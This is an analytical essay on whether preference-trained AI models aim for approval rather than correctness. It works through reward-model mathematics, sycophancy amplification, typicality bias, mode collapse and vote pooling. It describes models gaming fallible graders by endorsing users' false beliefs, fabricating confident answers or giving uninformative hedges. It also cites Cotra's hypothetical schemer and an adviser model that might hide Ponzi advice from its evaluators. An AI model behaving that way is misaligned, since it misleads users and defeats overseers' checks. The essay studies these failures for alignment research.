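# Do preference-trained AI models aim for acceptable answers rather than correct ones?

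## What satisficing means for a model trained on approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, which learn only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly through preference training. People, or other models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the model to give answers that these judges would prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgements record approval, which developers can collect on almost any subject. Approval can differ from correctness when a judge misses a mistake or likes an answer's style. Critics therefore worry that preference training steers models toward answers that are merely acceptable. Economists have called settling for an acceptable option *satisficing* since the 1950s, but the term fits preference training less well than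 it first appears to.

Suppose a user with no symptoms tests positive for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The test catches every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. The user tells an assistant that the result must mean a 95% chance of having the disease. A correct and firm answer is that the chance is about 2%, because among a thousand people the test flags one who is ill and about fifty who are not. A wrong and pleasing answer agrees that the chance is about 95% and praises the user for getting tested. A vague and safe answer says that results can mean many things, that accuracy varies and that a doctor can advise.

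Training on approval could favour any of these answers, depending on who grades them. A rater who does the arithmetic will pick 2%. A hurried rater who shares the user's intuition will pick 95%. A rater who is unsure, and reluctant to endorse a mistake about somebody's health, may well prefer the vague answer. An automatic check against the correct figure passes only the 2% answer.

### Simon's theory

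Economists of the early 1950s usually described a decision-maker who knows all the options, can work out the consequences of each and ranks every outcome on a single scale. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people do these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a decision-maker with limited information and computing power, who examines options one at a time and sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. This decision-maker takes the first option that reaches the dividing line between the two, called the aspiration level.

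His main example is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. If offers of $16,000 and $25,000 were available at once, the seller could simply take the higher one. But offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix, he calculated the best acceptance price for each day, which requires knowing the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Aspiration levels in general adjust this way, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce.

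In chess, satisficing greatly reduces the number of variations a player has to examine. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly won position, without checking whether another line is even better, can get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a 1956 sequel. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he named search and satisficing as the central ideas of both papers and distinguished them from the economist George Stigler's account of search. Stigler's buyer of a second-hand car keeps looking until the cost of another look equals its expected gain, so the buyer is still maximising, with the cost of searching included. A satisficer needs only a standard and a way to tell when an option meets it, and doesn't have to weigh the cost of searching against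 the likely gain.

### How approval becomes a score

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate example answers. The developers have the resulting model write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

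P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose 60 of 100 raters chose the 95% answer over the 2% answer in the medical example. The fitted scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(60/40), about 0.4 points, and the data don't indicate that it is wrong.

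The developers then let the model write fresh answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the model toward whatever scores high. Because hard pushing can produce odd text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) includes this standard objective among its building blocks. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the model after SFT and β for optimisation strength, it comes to:

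maximise E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r] is the average score of the model's answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β makes drift cheaper, so training pushes harder toward high scores. (Many papers give the letter β to the weight of the penalty, in which case a large β means a gentle push.)

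By 2026, a reward model fitted to human choices was only one of several graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares human feedback with two alternatives. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check of correctness, mostly in mathematics and coding. Rubrics break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. An AI judge, which is a general language model that scores answers in place of a person, assesses the criteria, and a formula combines the marks into one score. Rubrics can grade answers in subjects that no automatic check covers, but they depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Preference reward models can also grade these answers, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes, but they need a supply of preference judgements and can be opaque.

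According to the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules and test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a number, with the model being trained, which judges answers using rubrics. The same training improves both its judging and its answering, and people supply only a small and varied set of annotations. Other laboratories may divide the work differently, and the kinds of grading can also reinforce one another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open questions worked better than using either alone.

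Taking people out of the grading does not by itself bring approval closer to correctness. The two nearly coincide on a programming task with thorough tests, but a score for advice is still an opinion, whether a person or a model gives it. A model that grades its own answers may also pass errors it could not recognise while writing.

### Three claims behind one word

To say that preference-trained models "satisfice" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

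It can mean that the rater satisfices. Checking the medical answer takes a minute of arithmetic, and a rater with a long queue may settle for a quick impression, much as Jon Krosnick described survey respondents settling for a passable reply. This claim about people and their working conditions fits Simon's theory well, and it could be true regardless of what the model does.

Satisficing can mean that the model learns in training to accept any answer that reaches some level of approval, even if another answer would score higher. This would be Simon's strict sense of the term, with the model as the chooser.

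Satisficing can also mean that the model maximises approval, and that its answers look like satisficing only when measured by correctness. In that case, training has pushed the approval score as high as the penalty allows. If the grader cannot tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible, the score does not favour the correct one.

Standard preference training fits approval maximising because nothing in it sets a threshold for a good enough answer. Raters said only which of two answers was better, never whether either was good enough, so the data contain no threshold for the model to learn. Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point either, so adding ten to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. The training objective doesn't add a threshold, since it rewards a higher score however high the score already is.

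The drift penalty keeps training short of the highest possible score through a trade-off rather than a stopping rule. Training moves the model away from its starting behaviour as long as the gain in score exceeds the penalty for the added drift, which is the same reasoning Stigler's car buyer uses.

Pass-or-fail grading comes closer to a real threshold. The grader gives one point for a pass and nothing for a failure, like the two-valued pay-off in Simon's house-sale example, so all passing answers score the same. But the threshold is part of the grader rather than the model, and training still pushes the model to maximise its chance of passing.

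Simon's work gives some support for the looser use of "satisficing". In his Nobel lecture, he counted finding the best solution for a simplified world as one way to satisfice, alongside finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. In his example, factory planners who assume that all costs follow quadratic curves can compute an exact optimum for production and stocks, but that plan is satisfactory at best for the real factory. A reward model is also a simplified world, and the trained model's answers are close to optimal within it. How good they are outside it depends on how accurate the simplification is. In the medical example, a reward model that had learned the raters' mistake would favour an unsatisfactory answer.

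Developers could respond by raising the threshold if models stopped at one, but if models maximise approval, training them harder on the same scores pushes them further toward whatever the grader overvalues. In that case, developers need to improve the grader.

### A method that does use thresholds

For comparison, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes SITAlign, a system that deliberately builds in Simon's idea. It maximises one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level. It works while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), uses sample continuations to estimate how each would affect every final score, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. A secondary score gets only as much weight as it needs to meet its threshold, and none if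 it already meets it with room to spare.

A small experiment motivated this approach. The researchers had Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, write twenty answers to each of a set of safety-related prompts. They scored the answers with a harmlessness reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. Scores higher than that added little safety, so the researchers treated −12 as good enough.

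In the main test on such prompts, SITAlign beat a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of the scores by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful as a baseline's. The rival did better on harmlessness, as expected, because it keeps trying to increase it. Raising SITAlign's threshold likewise reduced helpfulness. All the models were small and GPT-4 was the only judge, so the result measures only approval. In a further test, on summaries, the researchers maximised general quality and held faithfulness to the source text to a threshold, so accuracy only had to be good enough. They left open whether thresholds would protect a model from over-optimising a flawed reward.

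### The strong claim

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described an early version of the worry about approval in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She compared developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only tests a child can devise. "Saints", who want to help, do well in the tests, but so do "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and "Schemers", who have plans of their own. Human evaluators are fallible in the same way, and will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model earns approval for its customers' returns and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes. Evaluators can mark such advice down once the scheme collapses, but she thought it unclear whether that would teach the model to be honest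 or to hide what it was doing.

Cotra was writing about models much more powerful than those of 2021, and the Sycophant was one of three outcomes she presented as possible. She also reported the optimists' reply that if raters reward honest answers where they can check them, training may most easily find a model that answers honestly everywhere, including where raters are confused or mistaken. The disagreement is about how behaviour generalises from checked questions to unchecked ones, and her analogy cannot settle it.

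In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues more boldly that confident fabrication in models already in use is a structural consequence of RLHF. Raters like full, polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so models learn to sound as if they know. DeVilling describes a reward landscape in which "truth carries no gradient". For example, a model with no access to shipping records says that a parcel should arrive in three to five business days. Another gives the time in Tokyo to the minute and admits that it has no clock only when the user objects. DeVilling calls this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth.

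That claim is too general, because truth does affect the score whenever raters catch an error and mark it down. The examples are also weak evidence about the cause, since a base model trained to continue text plausibly might invent a delivery time too. Showing that RLHF is responsible would require comparing the same model before and after it. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' replies for quality and empathy. The study did not assess accuracy separately, so it shows that approval can be measured without accuracy, but not whether the chatbot was less accurate.

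Maximising approval can produce the predicted confident fabrication, but it can also produce the vagueness that assistants are often criticised for. A model will learn overconfidence if its graders dislike "I don't know", and evasion if they fear endorsing a mistake. The theory predicts that a model's wording will not follow the evidence unless graders reward this. Testing the theory therefore requires distinguishing useful caution from padding.

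Hedges are informative if a model uses them more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it is wrong in 40% of the answers it hedges and 5% of those it states flatly, a reader can act on the difference. If it is wrong in 20% of both, the hedges don't help the reader judge which answers to trust. A hedge can also be informative by naming a condition that would change the answer, as in "About 2%, unless you had symptoms or some other reason to take the test." "Results can mean many things" is uninformative because it applies to any test and any patient.

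DeVilling cautions that a model's internal probabilities can be calibrated, meaning they match how often its answers are right, even when its prose is not. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of fifty trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if it writes "The answer is X" every time, users see none of the doubt and will trust fifteen wrong answers. DeVilling would have the wording change with confidence, from flat assertion above 90% to open doubt below 60%. Attaching the same doubtful phrase to every answer would not help users tell which answers are less certain.

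If models aim for approval at the expense of correctness, five things should show up in the evidence, two about graders and three about the models.

1. Raters miss errors. Where checking takes effort, people should often accept a wrong answer or even prefer it to a correct one. If raters caught nearly every error, maximising their approval would be close to maximising accuracy.

2. Graders reward surface features. Length, tidy formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user should raise an answer's score when its content stays the same, and this should hold for reward models and AI judges as well as for people.

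3. Approval rises without accuracy. As training pushes harder, scores should go on climbing while accuracy stalls or falls. A model that stopped at a threshold would show scores levelling off, and if accuracy rose in step with approval, the grader would be good enough for that task.

4. Hedges do not track error. Preference training should move a model's wording toward the graders' taste, bold or cautious, and leave it a poorer guide to which answers are wrong than the model's own probabilities are.

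5. Answers converge. Models that maximise similar scores should drift toward the same few high-scoring answers, even on open questions with many good ones. Satisficing in the strict sense gives no reason to expect this. Simon remarked that when a chess player takes the first winning move found, it is very hard to predict which move that will be, because it depends on the order in which the player happens to look.

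## How a rater's bias becomes a model's habit

For any fixed set of scores, a short formula gives the single best trade-off between score and drift. The formula can be used to calculate how far a given bias among raters would move a model's answers, and to identify when training on approval would favour correct answers even though raters miss many errors.

### The formula for the trained model

For a prompt x and a possible answer y, the ideal trained model has the probabilities

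π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x,y))

The first factor, π_base(y|x), is the probability that the starting model gives answer y. (This is the earlier π₀, so despite the label "base" it is usually the model after SFT.) The score r and the optimisation strength β come from the training objective. The exponential turns a score into a multiplier, so each extra point multiplies an answer's weight by e^β, about 2.7 when β is 1. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, Z(x), gives probabilities that add up to one. When β = 0, every multiplier is 1 and the model doesn't change.

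To see why this is the best solution, write the formula with its divisor, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(x,y) = (1/β) · [log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + log Z(x)]

Then put this expression into the training objective, E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base), for any candidate model π. The terms in π_base cancel and leave

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that maximising a score with a drift penalty amounts to matching the model to a target distribution, which one can examine before training anything.

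Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] · exp(β [r(A) − r(B)])

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that raters choose A over B. Training multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds at β = 1, and by the square of the raters' odds at β = 2.

Suppose that the starting model answers the medical question with the pleasing wrong answer (95%) with probability 0.3 and the correct one (2%) with probability 0.7. Raters prefer the wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The starting odds of the wrong answer are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and the raters' odds are 2.72. At β = 1, the product of these odds is 1.16, so the probability of the wrong answer rises to 54%. At β = 2, it rises to 76%. The table also shows the opposite case, in which raters prefer the correct answer by the same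 margin.

| Optimisation strength β | Share of wrong answers if 73% of choices favour the wrong one | Share of wrong answers if 73% of choices favour the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.3% |

In the first case, raters chose the correct answer more than a quarter of the time, yet at β = 5 the model hardly ever gives it. If the model had started with even odds, training at β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' split of 73 to 27. Any higher β exaggerates the majority's preference.

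### Which behaviours grow

Real models can give countless answers to a prompt, and an agreeable answer may also be short, well written or partly right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to a behaviour spread over many such answers. Let g(x,y) be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They proved that training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

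Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive, and the behaviour therefore becomes more common, exactly when answers that show the behaviour have a larger multiplier exp(βr) on average than the rest. In the medical example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.36 and Z is 1.52. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 0.24, from 30% to 54%.

They focused on sycophancy, which they defined narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, either explicitly or through the framing of a question. This definition excludes mistakes the model would make without that signal.

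For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting frequency. This factor is tiny when the model almost never agrees with the false belief, so Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune. Their inference holds only for moderate optimisation. If the wrong medical answer starts at 1% and keeps its one-point lead, its frequency rises to 2.7% at β = 1 but to 60% at β = 5.

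When optimisation is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition becomes much simpler. The change is then approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers)

Under weak optimization, sycophancy grows on a prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average. Stronger optimization can reverse this, because the exponential gives a few very high scores enormous weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nineteen in twenty corrections score 0 and the twentieth, an excellent one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.15. If agreeing answers start at 30% of the total, their share rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the excellent corrections dominate. Strong optimization can also increase sycophancy when agreeing answers score lower on average, if the reward model greatly overrates one kind of flattery.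 The gap in average reward-model scores therefore reliably predicts only the first part of training.

In preference training, the gap in mean score between answers that agree and answers that correct comes from the raters. Only comparisons between one answer of each kind show how raters weigh agreement against correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices as the average log-odds of preferring agreement. They prove that this average equals the gap in mean score if the raters' choices fit a Bradley-Terry model.

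Averaging log-odds can favor a different answer than counting wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds score is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections because the flattery loses so heavily. A developer who looked only at win rates would wrongly predict that a small amount of training on these scores would make the model agree more.

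Raters' real choices also may not fit a single scale of scores. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the raters' choices imply an average lead of 0.32 for agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put agreement 0.07 behind. They proved that the fitted scores still favor the same side as the raters if the raters' lean is large compared with the error of the fit.

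Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer agreement. An agreeing answer can feel kinder even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may share the user's misconception. The second reason would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers. They therefore conjecture that feedback from users on their own conversations makes models more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters, but did not test this.

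### The test on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher in practice, using questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark drawn partly from general-knowledge sets. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can but aren't sure. In other prompts the user challenges the model's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?"

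For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing a model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was slightly higher for the challenges than for the suggestions, and it was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

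These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but with far too many exceptions for a user to rely on them. Some of the measured preference may have nothing to do with agreement, because the two instructions can produce responses that differ in style as well as verdict, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Agreement is also not always an error in these prompts, since one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

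The researchers then tested whether the measured gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation without any training. The researchers split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher mean score, and let a separate model answer freely. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

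Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If the pleasing medical answer always scores higher, however slightly, the method returns it whenever it appears among the N candidates. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being the pleasing answer, the method returns that answer 51% of the time with two candidates, 76% with four and 94% with eight. A tiny lead therefore does as much damage as a large one, unlike in training with a drift penalty.

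The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so a link between the two is unsurprising. It is more informative that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carried over to another model's spontaneous ones. The researchers also compared a publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This evidence from actual training agrees with the theory, but it comes from a single pair of models.

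Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy: subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derived the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level, and proved that, of all models meeting this condition, the resulting one is closest to the ordinary trained model. In the medical example λ is 1, which cancels the wrong answer's lead. The wrong answer then stays at 30%, so the penalty keeps training from making it more common but doesn't make it less common than it was before.

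They did not test the penalty in training. The penalty needs a detector that recognises both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and endorsement can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the score in best-of-N selection. It is not yet known whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

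### How much checking is enough

Raters do not need to catch every error for training to favour correct answers. Suppose that raters check a share c of the comparisons between the correct medical answer and the pleasing one, and always choose correctly when they check. When they don't check, they choose the pleasing answer 70% of the time. The correct answer then wins a share of

c + 0.3 · (1 − c)

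This exceeds one half when c is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. The next table applies the trained model's formula to the resulting odds, with the wrong answer again starting at 30%.

| Comparisons checked | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Share of wrong answers at β = 1 | Share of wrong answers at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
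| 40% | 58% | 24% | 8% |
| 60% | 72% | 14% | 0.4% |

When raters check the answers in 40% of comparisons, they still choose the wrong answer in 42% of all comparisons, but a model strongly optimised on their choices almost never gives it. This is because optimisation exaggerates the majority preference, which here favours the correct answer. Approval and correctness can therefore agree even when grading is quite careless, and showing that raters often err does not establish that training on their choices makes a model less accurate.

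The share of comparisons that raters must check for the correct answer to win most of the time depends on how often they pick the pleasing answer without checking and how reliable their checks are. If they pick the pleasing answer in 90% of unchecked comparisons and checking always finds the correct one, they must check more than 4 in 9. If they pick it in 70% of unchecked comparisons and checking finds the correct answer only 80% of the time, they must check more than 40%. Studies of raters at work can supply realistic values for these rates.

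An average checking rate can also mislead. Suppose raters check half of the arithmetic comparisons and a tenth of the history comparisons, with equal numbers of each. The average, 30%, is just above the threshold. But a reward model can distinguish arithmetic from history, and in history the correct answer wins only 37% of comparisons. Training would make the model more accurate in arithmetic but more pleasing in history. The optimists Cotra described hoped that honesty learned on checked questions would spread to unchecked ones. The formula treats every prompt separately, so any such spread would have to come from how neural networks generalise.

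### A preference for the typical

Raters may have leanings that have nothing to do with the user's beliefs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and that they take statements which are easy to process to be truer and better. As a measure of how typical an answer is, Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of its probability under a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. They write the score as

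r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_base(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term for each prompt, which cancels when answers are compared.) Substituting this score into the formula for the trained model gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β r_true(x,y))

The bias thus raises the base distribution to a power greater than one. When answers are equally good, their relative probabilities depend only on their base probabilities and this power. For example, two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have weights of 0.216 and 0.064 at power 3, so their probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23. The more common joke becomes even more likely, although no rater thought it was funnier.

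The same arithmetic applies to errors. A preference for typical answers makes a model more accurate when most people would answer correctly, but when a misconception is more common than the truth, the correct answer has to be enough better in quality to make up for being less typical.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer whose relative typicality was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one whose relative typicality was one standard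 deviation below. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That comparison did not hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 rather than people annotated one of the datasets.

It is less certain that this lean is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may well be more typical of the text a base model has learned from. Part of the estimated α could then reflect real differences in quality.

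The estimates also can't be put straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer were 200 tokens long, the power would be 1 + 0.57β/200, reaching 3 only when β is about 700. Some developers train that hard, but at β = 10 the power would be 1.03 and the effect barely noticeable. The study gives good evidence that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence about how much of the narrowing in released models this explains.

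The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model whose answers have narrowed gives its most typical joke when asked for one. When it is asked for five with probabilities, they argue, its most typical response is a spread of jokes similar to the spread in its original training text. Their proof assumes that the model always gives its most likely response.

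In their experiments on poems, stories and jokes, this method, Verbalized Sampling, made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, and the average was 3.01 with the method and 1.83 with direct requests. When a preference-trained model wrote poems, the method kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept 23.8%. On questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, the method produced more of the valid answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct. Larger models gained more, and weaker ones sometimes wrote worse answers when given the more complicated request.

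These results show that trained models retain a good deal of variety. They cannot show that typicality bias had suppressed it, because asking for a spread of answers might help regardless of what caused the narrowing.

### A single peak without biased raters

A model's answers can become narrow even without biased raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under commonly used settings, the target distribution often has only one peak. When it does, even perfect optimisation would produce a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

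One reason is that the training target weights each answer by an exponential function of its score. A weight of 0.001 on the drift penalty is common, they write, which corresponds to β = 1,000. If two answers are equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1, the target makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A difference that small could easily be noise in the reward model. Developers may stop training long before a model reaches this target, but training pushes the model towards it.

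Giving two answers the same score does not solve the problem, because the exponential factors cancel and the answers keep the relative probability they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Under pass-or-fail grading, a correct but unusual answer therefore remains less likely than a correct and common one. Long answers can easily differ in starting probability by many orders of magnitude, and then the target again has one dominant peak.

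GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simple task. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most produced 1, which the starting model already produced more often.

Their fix changes the scores rather than the raters. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and adjusts the score of every answer above it, adding more for answers that the starting model rarely gives. The adjustment is just large enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target distribution. The threshold works something like Simon's aspiration level, since the method treats every answer above it as equally worth giving. In many runs on the number task, the model trained this way learned to produce 1 and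 2 about equally often.

They also trained a small chat model on open-ended requests using a preference reward model. A standard method reached a score of 15.6 in training and 1.28 from a second reward model not used in training. Two versions of the new method, which treats small differences in score as meaningless, scored slightly lower in training (15.4 and 15.3) but higher with the second reward model (1.45 and 1.60). They also did better on most measures of variety, though not on the one based on similarity of meaning. Both reward models measured approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers were also more accurate.

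### Exact optimisation, unlimited data and a fixed reward

The runs on the number task went further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the target keeps the two numbers in their starting proportion, so a model that sometimes said 2 before training should have continued to do so. But the formula assumes exact optimisation, while real training adjusts a neural network in small steps based on samples of its own answers.

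Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on those steps. In a simplified model of training, each answer's update is proportional to how often the model currently gives that answer. If two correct answers have equal scores but one is slightly more common, the common one gets a larger boost, becomes more common still and gets an even larger boost next time. They conclude that this narrowing is unavoidable as long as developers maximise expected reward, but their derivation covers only the reward term. A drift penalty counteracts the narrowing, and at the exact optimum it would restore the original proportion. The feedback loop is a plausible account of how training goes wrong before it reaches that optimum.

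A network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman analysed this case for pass-or-fail rewards, using an example with three valid answers and two invalid ones. One candidate model spreads its answers almost exactly as the target does, but passes 93% of the time. Another passes 98% of the time, but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When optimisation is strong enough, the second model scores better on the objective, because the five-point gain in pass rate outweighs the loss of variety. Stronger optimisation can thus move a real model away from the well-spread solution that the theory predicts.

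Shapira and colleagues also assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. An actual reward model is trained on a limited number, so its scores for answers unlike any that raters judged are estimates. Its errors matter most for rare answers with inflated scores. An answer that the starting model gives once in a million times would appear about half the time at β = 10 if the reward model overrated it by just 1.4 points. This could happen even if no rater preferred such an answer, so a trained model can acquire habits from gaps in the data rather than from raters' bias.

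Even β can vary during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models chose a target amount of drift and let a controller adjust the penalty by at most 2% per step to keep drift near that target. Because β in such a run is whatever value produces the chosen drift, the run is hard to compare with a row in a table.

The reward can also change, because developers may collect new comparisons on the trained model's answers and refit the reward model. The formula does not cover this, since it takes the scores as given. A second round gives raters a chance to notice a new trick and mark it down, but it does not correct errors they still cannot recognise, and a bias that survives each round multiplies the odds again.

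## How pooling many raters' votes favours compromise answers

Preference training can favour noncommittal answers even if every rater is careful and unbiased. Careful raters still disagree, because they weigh evidence differently or want different things from an assistant. A standard reward model learns from all their choices together, without labels showing who made which, and gives each answer a single score. This amounts to an election under a voting rule that can rank an answer most raters find tolerable above one that more of them think best.

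Suppose a user asks which of two treatments works better for back pain. Answer A recommends the first treatment, answer B recommends the second, and answer H says that both have advantages and that it depends on the patient. The raters are doctors who have read the trials and interpret them differently.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an election rule, now called the Borda count, that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. Applied to answers, the rule ranks them by average win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the same order.

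Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would make the raters' choices more probable. At that point, every answer y satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Here z is drawn at random from the answers being compared, and an answer ties with itself. The left side is the average win rate the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's real average win rate. The left side depends on y only through its score and rises with that score, so an answer with a higher real average must have a higher score.

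The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and tends to score similar answers alike, so its ranking can differ from the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the theorem to disagreement between people and to any other "hidden context" that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

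### When the compromise wins

Suppose 45% of the doctors rank the answers A, H, B and 40% rank them B, H, A. The other 15% put H first and split evenly between A and B for second place. H then beats A with 55% of the votes (40 + 15) and B with 60% (45 + 15), an average of 57.5%. A narrowly beats B but loses to H, and averages 48.8%. H therefore gets the highest score, although 85% of the doctors rank a definite recommendation first.

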